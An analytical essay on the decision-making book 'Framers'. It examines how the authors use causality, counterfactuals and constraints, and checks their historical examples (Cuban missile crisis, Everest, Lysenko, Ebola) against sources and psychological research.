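# Framing in "Framers": how Francis de Véricourt and his co-authors use causality, counterfactuals and constraints

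## What the book means by a frame

*Framers* (2021), by Kenneth Cukier, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt, is a book about how people use mental models to make decisions. A mental model is a simplified representation of some part of reality that a person uses to understand it and predict what will happen. People use these models constantly, mostly without noticing. *Framers* argues that people decide better when they notice which model they are using, use it deliberately and change it when it doesn't fit, and that anyone can improve at this with practice.

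Cukier is a journalist at *The Economist*, and Mayer-Schönberger is a professor of internet governance and regulation at Oxford. They had already written *Big Data*, a bestseller about what people can learn from very large datasets. De Véricourt teaches management science at ESMT Berlin, a business school. The school's profile, *Francis de Véricourt*, lists his training as applied mathematics and computer science. He works on decision science, the study of how people and organisations choose and how they might choose better.

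Wilkinson interviewed de Véricourt, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger in January 2022 for *The Life and Business Changing Nature of Frames*, and Mayer-Schönberger explained how the book began. After *Big Data*, he and Cukier noticed that people with the same data still reached different conclusions, so something besides the data had to explain the difference. They asked de Véricourt, who replied (in Mayer-Schönberger's retelling) "it's about models". A three-year project followed. De Véricourt therefore supplied the starting diagnosis, but the three present the scheme as joint work. In the same interview, de Véricourt credits Cukier with persuading him, after some resistance, that people first need a vocabulary for talking about their frames.

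### Model, frame, framing

In "Framers", a frame is a mental model that someone has chosen and applied to a situation. A person may know that diseases spread through contact, but that knowledge becomes a frame only when she uses it, for example to decide whether to hold a party. Framing means deliberately using a mental model to find options before deciding.

Cukier and colleagues define frames as models that people choose, yet they also write that framing usually happens subconsciously. In the Wilkinson interview, de Véricourt defines framing more loosely, as applying a mental model to a problem. The most sensible reading is probably that everyone frames all the time, and that the book's advice is about the framing a person can bring under control.

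One of their examples is the American argument over masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. People who applied a health frame wanted a mandate and people who applied a freedom frame rejected it, although both groups had the same data. When Cukier retold the example to Wilkinson, he gave the objectors a different frame, describing them as people who thought of Covid as something like flu. Thinking of Covid as flu yields a prediction about how dangerous the disease is, which fits the definition of a mental model well. Caring most about freedom is closer to a value, and two people who agree on every prediction could still disagree about it. The book uses "frame" for both, so it helps to ask of each example whether the people in it disagree about how the world works or about what they want.

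Cukier and colleagues describe two uses of frames. When circumstances are new or have changed, choosing a frame gives a person new options. When circumstances are familiar, a frame saves mental effort by directing attention to a few things that matter. As Cukier points out in the interview, people would otherwise have to think every situation through from the beginning. The two uses conflict to some extent, because people save effort by not reconsidering the frame, and someone who has stopped reconsidering it may be slow to see that circumstances have changed.

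De Véricourt described the first of these jobs in January 2020, sixteen months before the book came out, in an interview about machine learning in *The data duels of decision making* (Coles, 2020). He used the moon landing as an example. People reached the Moon "on almost our first attempt", he said, and found what they expected, although nobody had been there to collect data. He credited this to "our ability to create representational models about how the universe works". He thought a machine would have needed far too much trial and error.

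Engineers did have data from the Moon before anyone stepped onto it in July 1969. Uncrewed Surveyor craft had been landing there since 1966, and the crews of Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 had flown around it. But the engineers had no past case of a crewed landing, so they relied on mechanics to calculate flights that no one had made. This seems enough to support de Véricourt's point that a model with the right causes in it can give usable predictions well outside past experience. But it is also about the most favourable case he could have picked, because the model was Newtonian physics, which is explicit, mathematical and had been tested over three centuries. The frames that people bring to a career move or a product launch are rarely anywhere near as explicit or well tested.

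### Options before choice

The book's central thesis, as Cukier and colleagues write in their own summary, is that great outcomes depend less on "the final moment of choosing" than on generating better alternatives to choose between. Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch, in *The Framing Phase*, that he and his co-authors had first planned to compare how people and machines make decisions. They changed course when they saw that a machine might well come to choose more rationally than a person between two given options, but that someone still had to come up with the options. He added that a person won't gain much from choosing skilfully among conventional options.

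In Baillie Gifford's *Frames of mind* (2022), he uses the example of getting home from central London. A person thinks of a taxi, the Underground, a bicycle or walking, and then imagines how each would go. The taxi would be comfortable but might get stuck, while the bicycle would be quicker but sweatier. In his view, producing the list of options matters more than comparing them.

This is partly true as a matter of logic, since even someone who always picks the best available option can't do better than the best one on the list. Adding a better option raises that limit, while choosing more carefully only brings a person closer to it. But whether people usually lose more through short lists than through bad picks is an empirical question, and the answer presumably varies a good deal. A family comparing mortgage offers has plenty of options and may well choose badly among them, whereas a government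 that sees only invasion or surrender has too few. Longer lists also make choosing harder.

The thesis goes against the emphasis of several decades of psychology. Researchers on decision biases, most famously Daniel Kahneman, have catalogued how people misjudge risks, contradict themselves and make choices that work against their own aims. In Haufe New Management's *We see the forest, not just the trees*, de Véricourt agrees that people have cognitive limits and that the research has exposed many bad decisions, but he complains that focusing only on people's weaknesses has hidden a strength.

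He also teaches the bias research. He told Coles that people fall into "decision traps" without knowing it, and that he presents mathematics to his students as a protection because a formal framework forces them to be consistent. A team can offer similar protection if its members hold different beliefs and challenge one another's assumptions. This teaching is compatible with his view of framing because the traps mostly impair how people weigh options, while framing is supposed to come earlier and supply those options.

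Another part of de Véricourt's teaching conflicts with the way the book argues. He warned Coles against rewarding managers for outcomes alone, because a good result may be luck and celebrating it doesn't teach people whether they decided well. *Framers* argues largely through stories with well-known endings, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane or Apple's iPhone. By his standard, a success is weak evidence about the framing behind it until someone has looked at how the people involved decided, and at others who framed the problem the same way and failed.

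### Not the framing effect, and not a paradigm shift

Psychologists already used the word "framing" for something else. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain result. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain result. Saving 200 of the 600 people means losing the other 400,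 so the wording alone moved the majority from the certain result to the gamble, a shift known as the framing effect.

Cukier and colleagues acknowledge the shared term and say that they mean a deliberate use of mental models "to elicit options prior to making a decision". The students in the experiment did not have to elicit options, because the experimenters supplied both programmes and tested whether a description could change a preference that should have stayed the same.

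Still, the two ideas are closer than *Framers* suggests. Tversky and Kahneman define a "decision frame" as a person's conception of the possible acts, their outcomes and the chances that connect them, and they trace it partly to the wording of the problem and partly to the person's own norms and habits. This is close to a mental model of the decision. They also wrote that reversals of preference between frames need not be irrational, since looking for other frames takes effort, whereas *Framers* summarises them as treating the effect simply as a flaw in reasoning. Three years later Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, recommended deliberately framing a problem in more than one way to check whether a preference survives. *Framers* instead recommends using a second frame to find new choices.

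In another of their 1981 experiments, students faced two gambles side by side, and 73 percent picked a pair that was strictly worse than another pair open to them. When the researchers added up each pair and showed the totals to a new group, every student picked the better one. The first group had the better option too, which counts against the thesis that most of the value lies in generating options. But the second group chose better because the problem was represented better, and on that point *Framers* seems right.

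"Framers" also distinguishes reframing, its word for switching to a different frame, from a paradigm shift, the term philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used in 1962 for a fundamental change in the concepts and practices of a field. The book counts every paradigm shift as reframing. Copernicus, for example, reframed astronomy when he put the sun at the centre in place of the Earth. But not all reframing is a paradigm shift, because paradigms belong to whole disciplines and rarely change. One person can switch frames over a family quarrel without changing anything beyond it.

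### Three elements that need one another

"Framers" describes three elements of working with a frame. Causal reasoning is thinking about what causes what, so that a person can predict the result of an action. A counterfactual is an imagined version of reality in which one or more things are different. A constraint limits what a person imagines, so that the alternatives stay relevant and possible to act on.

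A riddle that Mayer-Schönberger put to Fitch shows how causality, counterfactuals and constraints fit together. You have as much water as you like and two unmarked pitchers, one holding five quarts and the other three, and you need to measure exactly four quarts. You fill the large pitcher and pour from it into the small one until the small one is full, which leaves two quarts in the large one. You then empty the small pitcher, pour the two quarts into it, and refill the large one. The small pitcher has room for one more quart, and pouring that quart from the large pitcher leaves four.

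Each pour you imagine before touching the water is a counterfactual. Without causal knowledge of what pouring does, you could imagine tipping the pitcher but couldn't tell how much water would remain. The constraints (no markings, no third vessel, nothing physically impossible) rule out answers such as "measure out four quarts". Someone who knew the causes and constraints but couldn't imagine the steps would have to experiment at the tap.

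De Véricourt described the same dependence to Wilkinson. He said that every frame includes some causal claim, and that nobody runs a counterfactual "in a vacuum", because explanations and constraints control it. For example, he said, if we imagine a world without carbon dioxide emissions and see that it doesn't warm, we know that emissions and warming are connected. But the imagined world stays cool only because the causal model already contains that connection. The exercise shows what the model implies, and confirming it takes physics and measurement. A counterfactual is only as reliable as the causal belief behind it, and Cukier and colleagues readily admit that people's causal beliefs are often wrong.

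### Earlier work on mental models

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik described much of this idea in 1943. He proposed that the mind builds small working models of the outside world, and he compared them to the model that engineers floated in a tank when they designed the liner *Queen Mary*. Testing the model was cheaper and more convenient than trying out shapes at full size. He thought the nervous system similarly lets a person try out several bridge designs without building each one and sending a train across it.

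Craik still believed that reasoning itself ran on verbal rules. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later developed a theory that dropped this assumption (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024, *Reasoning about possibilities*). It holds that people picture the situations that a set of statements allows and accept whatever is true in all of them. Experiments support the theory by showing that people reason faster and more accurately when the statements allow one situation than when they allow several.

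The theory also predicts particular mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark is standing at the window and looking into the garden. You then learn that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is watching television. But the statement about Mark may be the true one, in which case Jane could be kneeling there without watching television. People go wrong because their quick models represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. *Framers* lists economy among the benefits of a frame, but here it leads to mistakes even in a problem of two sentences.

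Counterfactuals were also part of this tradition. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* explains that, in Johnson-Laird's theory, a person answers a "what if" question by comparing a model of the actual situation with another model that differs from it as little as possible.

The contribution of Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt is mainly practical. Johnson-Laird set out to explain how people reason, while *Framers* is meant to help them reason better by showing which part of a model to adjust, when to give the model up and where to find another. The book also broadens the idea of a mental model. In Johnson-Laird's experiments, a mental model is a temporary picture of one situation, such as Jane by the fire, but a frame in the book can be an outlook that a person carries between situations for years, such as the capitalist's or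 the environmentalist's. The laboratory evidence is about temporary models, so it only indirectly supports claims about lasting outlooks.

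## Finding options within a frame

Once someone has chosen a frame, she can work through the three elements in order. She states what she believes causes what, asks what would happen if something were different, and then adjusts the limits on what she is prepared to imagine. *Framers* ends with a short guide to this process. Morgan (2022), whose review *In the frame?* appeared in *The Psychologist*, thought the guide was reason enough to read the book.

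For the causal step, Cukier and colleagues suggest asking why you reached a conclusion, and how the world must work if you expect a certain thing to happen. De Véricourt gave Haufe New Management more specific advice on the next step than the guide does. He suggests that people look for the constraints they already work under, often without knowing it, and ask what would happen if they loosened or removed each one. Many what-if questions are about constraints, so the order of the steps isn't strict, and people will probably go back and forth between them.

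The guide gives three rules for adjusting constraints:

- Change what is easiest to change. Mayer-Schönberger explained to Fitch that this means changes people can start and steer themselves, since a plan that waits for evolution or divine intervention will come too late.
- Change little at first, and consider bigger changes gradually. Small changes are more likely to happen and easier to control.
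- Stay consistent, by checking whether the change contradicts something else you believe.

Cukier and colleagues give the example of someone with a flat tyre who looks at the jack and wrench in the boot and pictures how they might work, but doesn't consider antigravity.

Mayer-Schönberger gave Haufe an example that goes through all the steps. People usually treat heating as a question of which machine should produce the heat. The underlying causal model is simpler, in which a room stays warm if it gains as much heat as it loses. The counterfactual is a building with no heating machine. An architecture firm found that people and their electrical appliances could give off enough heat, and that leaving out central heating made construction and heating 30 percent cheaper. The firm dropped the constraint that a machine must do the heating, but heat gains still have to match losses, so the walls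 must insulate very well and the same idea would fail in a draughty cottage.

When there are too many constraints to keep in mind, the guide recommends building them into a physical model. An architect with a cardboard model doesn't have to remember that a staircase is too wide for the hall, because it won't fit. The model reduces the mental work of comparing reality with an alternative. Byrne (2026) points out in *Imaginative Thought* that this comparison means holding both in working memory, suppressing one to attend to the other, and switching between them.

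The rule about small changes has a drawback that the guide doesn't mention. Someone who takes only small steps and keeps the ones that help can end up with the best option nearby and miss a much better one further away. Mayer-Schönberger described this problem to Fitch, though while arguing for diverse groups, as that of a climber on a summit who can't tell whether it is the highest in the range. The guide partly addresses it by allowing "more elaborate modifications" later, but doesn't specify when to start them.

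### The pitcher puzzle, move by move

The four-quart pitcher puzzle is older than the book. Science News calls a version in litres a classic brainteaser, and Sarah Flannery, author of *In Code*, remembers her father giving it to her when she was about five. The table breaks the solution into six moves and shows what each element contributes.

| Imagined move (counterfactual) | What it produces (cause) | Limit that matters (constraint) | Large | Small |
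|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the large pitcher | Water rises to the brim | With no markings, only a full pitcher is a known amount | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Pour into the small one until it is full | Three quarts leave, two stay | The small pitcher holds three | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Empty the small pitcher | Its space is free again | Water is unlimited, so waste is allowed | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Pour the two quarts into the small one | Room for one more quart remains | There is no third vessel to store them in | 0 | 2 |
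| 5. Refill the large pitcher | Five known quarts again | Water is unlimited | 5 | 2 |
| 6. Pour into the small one until it is full | One quart leaves, four stay | The small pitcher holds three | 4 | 3 |

Starting with the small pitcher also works, but takes eight moves.

An unnoticed constraint can keep a solver from using the third move, emptying a pitcher. If she assumes that she shouldn't waste water, she will never reach four quarts, because filling and pouring alone lead back to amounts she has already had. The puzzle's rules allow her to throw water away, so her assumption is the kind of constraint that de Véricourt tells people to look for.

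The solver can find a shorter answer by loosening a different constraint, most people's assumption that "unmarked" means they can measure only whole pitchers. If the pitchers have straight sides, she can tilt a full one until the water just reaches from the lip to the far edge of the base, which leaves exactly half. Half of five plus half of three is four. She is still measuring water with two pitchers, so the frame hasn't changed, but she has added a piece of causal knowledge and an assumption about the pitchers' shape, and the method fails if they bulge.

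### Kennedy and the missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. As Mayer-Schönberger tells the story to Fitch, the military leaders around President Kennedy suggested bombing or invading the island, but Kennedy and his closest staff worried that these options came from too tight a constraint, namely that the United States had to destroy the missiles. The missiles still needed supplies and personnel (a causal assumption), so a blockade might keep them from ever becoming operational (a counterfactual). The Americans might also give up their own missiles in Turkey, which they hardly needed, so that the Soviets could save face.

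Kennedy secretly recorded the meetings, and the recordings support the claim that the constraint was loosened, but not the roles that *Framers* gives the participants. On the first day, October 16, Kennedy said "we're going to take out these missiles", and several civilian advisers also favoured an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a blockade that evening. So it was the president who most needed to loosen the constraint, and he did so over the following days.

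The causal assumption held up less well. Nuclear warheads had reached Cuba before the blockade began, crews kept working with the equipment they had, and by October 28 American intelligence judged all the medium-range launchers operational. The blockade did keep out the longer-range missiles, which were still at sea, but otherwise it mainly allowed time for bargaining. The trade over Turkey also owed a good deal to the Soviets. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded it on October 27. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed it, but Kennedy's brother Robert promised it privately to the Soviet ambassador that night. The case is decent evidence that dropping "we must destroy them" opened up better options, but poor evidence that those options worked for the reasons people had imagined.

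### Everest without bottled oxygen

Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler reached the top of Everest on May 8, 1978, the first people to do so without supplemental oxygen. ESMT Berlin's *Book release* (2021) presents the climb as a lesson in solving problems that look intractable. Mayer-Schönberger told Haufe New Management that earlier expeditions had carried oxygen and provisions higher and higher, whereas Messner and Habeler saw that they could adjust their speed. If they went up and down fast enough, the lack of oxygen would be too brief to matter. In his view they kept the same frame, since they were still mountaineers.

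Speed did matter, and Habeler got from the summit back to the highest camp, nearly 8,000 metres up, in about an hour. But the climb from that camp had taken roughly eight hours, and it followed weeks of acclimatising, which nobody can rush. The pair also relied on the camps of the large Austrian expedition they belonged to. The thin air seemed dangerous to them at the time, and Habeler hurried down partly because he feared brain damage.

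It seems more accurate to say that Messner and Habeler dropped the constraint "nobody can climb Everest without bottled oxygen", and that speed near the top helped them survive. There were already reasons to doubt that constraint. Edward Norton had come within 300 metres of the summit without bottled oxygen in 1924, and in 1975 Messner and Habeler had tried their fast two-man style on a lower 8,000-metre peak. In 1981 an American medical expedition measured the air pressure on the summit and found it higher than standard tables implied, which helps explain why the climb is possible. Messner and Habeler couldn't have known this. They partly misunderstood the danger but tested it sensibly, in stages, which fits the rule about small changes better than the story of a single insight does.

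### An Earth without human emissions

Cukier and colleagues open their chapter on counterfactuals with the American scientist Eunice Foote and the climate modeller Inez Fung. In the 1850s Foote filled glass cylinders with different gases, put them in the sun and read the thermometers inside. The carbon dioxide grew hotter than ordinary air and took far longer to cool. Cukier retells this in a podcast and adds that factories emitting the gas would therefore warm the planet.

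That last step is his, not Foote's. In her 1856 paper, she imagined a different counterfactual, an earlier Earth with more carbon dioxide in its air, and concluded that it would have been hotter. Her equipment couldn't separate sunlight from the invisible heat that the ground gives off, which gases must trap to produce the greenhouse effect. Three years later, John Tyndall measured gases absorbing that kind of heat. Foote had found a real effect and drawn the right conclusion, but she hadn't isolated the mechanism.

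In Cukier's account, Fung then compared an Earth with humans to an Earth without them while working at NASA in the 1980s. This required a simulation because there is only one Earth. The best-known NASA paper from those years, which Fung wrote with James Hansen and others in 1988, made a slightly different comparison. It compared climate projections under three paths for future emissions with a run that held the atmosphere as it was in 1958. The comparison Cukier describes became standard later. Researchers run a climate model with only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes, and again with human ones added. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that humans had caused about 1.07°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, and that natural influences had contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C.

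The constraint here is to keep everything else the same. If the modellers also changed how the sun varied in the imagined world, they couldn't tell which change had made the difference. Support from outside the model comes partly from measurements showing that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the air below has warmed, which extra carbon dioxide should cause but a brighter sun should not.

This counterfactual is used to find a cause, whereas the ones about Cuba and Everest were used to find possible actions. *Framers* treats both uses as the same skill. They are surely related, but someone can be certain that emissions warm the planet and still have no good plan for cutting them.

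### What people imagine, and which facts they change

Psychologists have good evidence that people run what-if simulations without being asked to. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues showed people 18 clips in which two billiard balls, A and B, collide and B then goes through a gate or misses it. One group rated whether B would have gone through if A had been absent. A second group rated whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it from going through. A control group rated only how clearly B had gone in or missed. The researchers recruited 40 people and kept the ten in each group with the most complete eye-tracking data.

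Their theory is that people judge a cause by mentally removing it:

P(A caused the outcome) = P(outcome without A ≠ actual outcome | what happened in the scene)

When B misses, people should agree strongly that A prevented it from going in if B would almost certainly have gone in without A, and disagree if B would have missed anyway. To estimate the probability that B would have gone in without A, the researchers' model deletes A, replays B's path many times with small random wobbles, and counts how often B goes in. In the team's earlier work with these clips, the theory's predictions correlated with people's average causal judgments at 0.96.

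The eye movements suggest that people do this as they watch. Those who had to judge causes looked along the path B would have taken without A, even though their question didn't mention that path, while the control group didn't. Each group had only ten people, but the researchers had calculated that this was enough because they had found very large effects before. Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024) had people play a virtual ball-shooting game and then replay actual or counterfactual events in their heads while facing a blank screen. Their eye movements matched the events they were imagining. Something similar seems to hold outside physics, since *Causal Judgment in the Wild* used forecasts and the list of states Joe Biden won to predict which states people thought had caused his 2020 election win.

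At *Framing Decisions* (2021), a Berkman Klein Center launch event, Mayer-Schönberger cited research of this kind as a sign that people constantly think a few moves ahead. In the billiards study, however, participants were looking back. They already knew what to remove and did not have to invent a shot. The study supports the claim that causal and counterfactual thinking go together, but it does not show whether practising counterfactuals gives people better options.

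When people imagine alternatives without prompting, they tend to change what was unusual. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described a man who dies in a car crash on the way home, and asked people to complete the thought "if only". People imagined him taking a different route far more often when he had departed from his usual one that day. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* describes a similar theory by Halpern and Hitchcock, in which people prefer to imagine more normal worlds. After a fire, for example, they imagine the arsonist not lighting the match but rarely imagine air without oxygen.

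This complicates the rule about changing what is easiest to change, because a fact can be easy to imagine differently but hard to change in practice, or the reverse. Other experiments show that people also tend to undo things someone could have controlled, such as a stop for a beer on the way home, which fits the rule better. But they still tend to undo what was unusual. A manager whose project failed in the week a key employee was ill will readily imagine the employee healthy. She is less likely to imagine a different approval process, which she could change, because the process was the same as ever.

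Imagining can also change a person's opinion of an option without giving her any new information. Byrne describes experiments in which people rated immoral acts, such as insisting that an airline move a Muslim passenger to another seat, at around 5 to 10 on a 100-point scale of acceptability. Twenty seconds of imagining circumstances that would make the act acceptable was enough to raise their ratings to about 45 to 50. Someone who likes a plan more after picturing the conditions under which it would succeed should therefore probably distrust that change of opinion.

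### Does thinking outside the box do harm?

On constraints, De Véricourt told Haufe New Management that thirty years of research show that urging people to think outside the box makes them less creative, less innovative and worse at deciding. He named no study. His school's announcement of the book says only that the phrase misses the mark, and the publisher Penguin calls such thinking "useless". The research fits "useless" rather better than "harmful".

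The phrase is usually traced to a puzzle in which people must join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pencil. The lines have to run beyond the square. When Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people this in 1981, more succeeded than without the hint, but most still failed. The hint removed a mistaken constraint but didn't show people where to draw the lines. Other experiments have found that telling people to be creative tends to make their ideas more original, even if they produce fewer of them, so neither the hint nor the instruction seems to do harm.

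De Véricourt is on firmer ground when he says that people need constraints. In experiments by Ronald Finke around 1990, people invented more creative objects when the experimenter dictated both the parts and the kind of object than when they had more choice. *Designing Inside the Box* gives the writer David Epstein's explanation, that people with total freedom reach for what is familiar. Epstein's example is the pianist Keith Jarrett, who had to play a defective piano in Cologne in 1975, worked around its faults and made a bestselling record. (A great many pianists have presumably met a bad piano and played a bad concert.)

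In 2009 De Véricourt wrote a case study of a large European logistics company that had set out to cut its carbon emissions. The new constraint made employees look for savings across departments and with suppliers, and the company lowered its emissions while improving its profits. He adds that this won't always happen.

The broadest test is a 2019 review of 145 empirical studies by Oguz Acar, Murat Tarakci and Daan van Knippenberg. *Creativity and Innovation Under Constraints* found support for a middle range. With too few constraints, people get complacent and settle for their first idea, and with too many they lose both room and motivation. The kind of constraint also matters, since a tight budget, a prescribed method and a demanding specification work differently. This supports de Véricourt's view that some limits help. But it also means that someone with too many constraints should remove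 a few, so "think outside the box" can be sound, if crude, advice. At the launch event, Mayer-Schönberger himself gave the example of the choreographer Martha Graham, who told dancers to rip off their corsets and then gave them a different discipline of movement.

### Too tight and too loose

When constraints are too tight, a person sees only the conventional options, and often only one. IMD's *Rethinking out of the box* reports Paul Nutt's research on important decisions in organisations. Decision makers considered only one option in seven cases out of ten, and over half of those decisions failed, compared with less than a third of the decisions with two or more options. This doesn't prove that a second option would have prevented the failures. Organisations may consider only one option when they are short of time or already in trouble, and either could cause failure by itself.

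Success can tighten constraints too. Lenski's *Is the Einstellung effect interfering with your problem solving?* uses another pitcher puzzle, in which you measure 100 units with pitchers that hold 21, 127 and 3. You fill the largest, pour off 21 once and 3 twice, and 100 remain. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people who had solved several puzzles this way kept using the same method on later ones that needed only a single subtraction. They had the causal knowledge they needed, but had stopped asking what else they could do with the pitchers.

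Constraints that are too loose produce options that nobody can use. De Véricourt describes these as wild ideas that no longer relate to reality or solve the problem. A wild idea may still be worth having if someone then works out what would make it feasible, so the mistake is mostly in stopping before that step. In his conversation with Fitch, Mayer-Schönberger gives the example of hoping to solve environmental problems by sending a million people to Mars. He would rather people switched to LED bulbs and put timers on their air conditioners. Although an LED bulb is a small change for a household, physicists spent decades developing the blue light that white LEDs depend on, using a material that many of their colleagues had given up on.

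## Choosing a frame and changing it

Adjusting constraints won't help someone whose frame is wrong for the problem. Cukier and colleagues call it misframing when someone applies a frame that doesn't fit the situation or the goal. When de Véricourt spoke to Haufe New Management, he compared this to hammering in a nail with a screwdriver. The screwdriver itself is fine, and he and his co-authors likewise hold that no frame is bad in itself, with one exception.

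Mayer-Schönberger illustrated this to Fitch with the flat Earth. Someone measuring a garden can safely assume the ground is flat, because over 30 metres the Earth's surface curves away from a straight line by less than a tenth of a millimetre. Over 30 kilometres it curves away by about 70 metres, so an engineer lining up two radio masts can't ignore it. On this account, a frame fits when the things it leaves out are too small to spoil the result the person wants.

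The test is easy to apply to a garden because we already have a better model of the Earth and can calculate how wrong the flat one is. People facing a hard decision usually don't have the better model yet. Some frames also seem to fit nothing. Cukier and colleagues mention the *Fasciculus Medicinae*, a fifteenth-century medical book that matched parts of the body to signs of the zodiac, and note that it never cured anyone. It is hard to think of a medical goal those charts would have suited. Their causal claims were false, and it seems more natural to call the frame bad than to call it good but misapplied.

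### Where to look for another frame

When a frame stops fitting, Cukier and colleagues advise looking first in your repertoire, the set of frames you already have. If none of them suits, they recommend adapting one from another field, and inventing a new one only as a last resort, since that is hardest. This order also runs from the most tested frame to the least. You know from experience where a familiar frame fails, and a borrowed one has worked elsewhere, but a new one has no record.

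People who know more frames are more likely to choose one that fits. De Véricourt told Haufe that business schools help by teaching students frames from finance, marketing and other fields and letting them work out which suits a case. He was also reading about Maya history, without aiming to become an expert, because the way such a distant people solved their problems might be useful one day.

Even so, the advice is to reframe rarely. Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch that most attempts fail and that people don't get better at reframing even when they occasionally succeed, whereas practice does improve their work within a frame. The guide adds that people who keep switching become disoriented. Mayer-Schönberger cited no figures, and Stefan Michel takes the opposite view in IMD's *How to drive your own breakthrough through reframing* (2025), that people can learn to reframe.

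Psychologists have tested something close to borrowing a frame. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in the early 1980s, people had to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. Only about one in ten thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Other participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once. Around three in ten of them solved the problem without a hint, and about three quarters did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many people therefore had a usable frame in memory but didn't think of applying it, which supports Mayer-Schönberger's pessimism. But people who had compared two such stories beforehand needed the hint less often, so some kinds of practice probably help.

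### Two borrowed frames

Mayer-Schönberger's example of a difficult reframing is the discovery of nuclear fission. He told Fitch that the German chemist Otto Hahn bombarded uranium with neutrons, saw a surge of energy that chemistry couldn't explain, and wrote to the physicist Lise Meitner, who recognised it as fission.

In December 1938 Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, where they had expected something close to uranium in weight. Hahn saw no surge of energy. Meitner, who had fled Nazi Germany and was living in Sweden, discussed his letter with her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist. Inference quotes Frisch's recollection that the news was so startling that he was inclined to doubt it. Meitner and Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, a model that nuclear physicists already used, and saw that it could stretch and split.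 They then calculated how much energy the split must release.

This looks more like successful borrowing than thinking afresh after borrowing had failed, which is how Mayer-Schönberger presents it. Hahn's chemistry had worked, since chemical analysis identified the barium. The frame that failed was the assumption that neutrons could only turn uranium into elements of similar weight, which Meitner had shared for years. The discovery needed both physics and chemistry. According to The New York Review of Books, Hahn lacked knowledge of physics when he and Meitner began working together, and she was inexperienced in chemistry.

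Borrowing a frame went much worse in Soviet farming. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whom Stalin favoured, taught that plants of the same kind don't compete, so farmers could sow them close together. Cukier and colleagues write that this misapplied communist class theory to crops and contributed to famines that killed millions.

Historians give Lysenko a smaller part. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people before he had much power over agriculture, and most historians blame forced collectivisation and the state's seizure of grain. He promoted close planting mainly in the 1940s. The Chinese government ordered it in 1958, and it probably worsened the famine that followed, though collectivisation and grain seizures were the main causes there too. Cukier and colleagues also write that the Soviet Union increased its cultivated land a hundredfold. That would have been about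 five times the country's total area, so the figure can only apply to some smaller category, such as land farmed by Lysenko's methods.

Taking an idea from another field wasn't in itself the mistake. Cukier and colleagues admire the economist Andrew Lo for borrowing evolution from biology to describe markets as constantly adapting instead of settling into equilibrium. But other economists are free to test Lo's idea and reject it. The Soviet state imprisoned people who challenged Lysenko's, among them the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943.

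### Ebola in 2014

The guide also mentions a trade-off between tight frames, which are fast but limited, and broad ones, which take in more but need more time. De Véricourt's best-documented case of frame choice involves this trade-off. He and Gilles Hilary, a professor of accounting, described it during the Ebola epidemic in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting Ebola*.

On March 31, 2014, there were 122 suspected cases of Ebola in Guinea. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said the cases were scattered more widely than in any earlier Ebola epidemic. The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak "relatively small still". WHO had compared the number of cases with those in past outbreaks. The number was about average and less than a third of the largest, and no earlier outbreak had required a costly international response. MSF had looked at what was unusual.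 Cases had appeared in several places at once, including Conakry, a city of about two million people, and the outbreak lay near the borders of three countries with poor health care, in a region new to the disease. WHO's frame was tight and gave an immediate answer. MSF's was broader and proved the better guide. WHO didn't declare an international emergency until August 8.

Seven years later, in *To win with AI, focus on our humanity*, de Véricourt (2021) summed up the case as "Same data, different frames, and opposite conclusions." He also wrote that the outbreak became a "global pandemic", but it was a catastrophic regional epidemic, and he had himself called it "West African" in 2018. WHO's final count was 14,124 cases in Sierra Leone, 10,678 in Liberia, 3,814 in Guinea and 36 across seven other countries, including 20 in Nigeria. De Véricourt also credits MSF with predicting an epidemic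 of unprecedented magnitude, but MSF was describing how widely the cases had already spread and didn't forecast their number.

Saying that WHO and MSF had the "same data" is also too simple. Both knew about the 122 cases, but it is less clear that they knew the same things about conditions on the ground, where MSF was treating patients. GloPID-R's *Data Sharing during West Africa Ebola Public Health Emergency* (2019) blames communication breakdowns for part of the delay in recognising how severe the outbreak was, and reports that barriers to sharing data were especially high between researchers and the people responding to the outbreak.

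A further difficulty comes from de Véricourt's own research. An organisation can believe that an epidemic is likely and still decide not to announce it. Suppose that p is the probability that an outbreak gets out of control, L is the loss that a timely warning would prevent, and C is the cost of a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 100 and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 for an aid organisation, it should warn once the probability passes about 1 percent. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 25 for a UN agency, because it damages trade and the agency's reputation, the agency should wait until the probability reaches 20 percent. If both put the probability at 10 percent, they would make opposite statements even if they framed the outbreak the same way.

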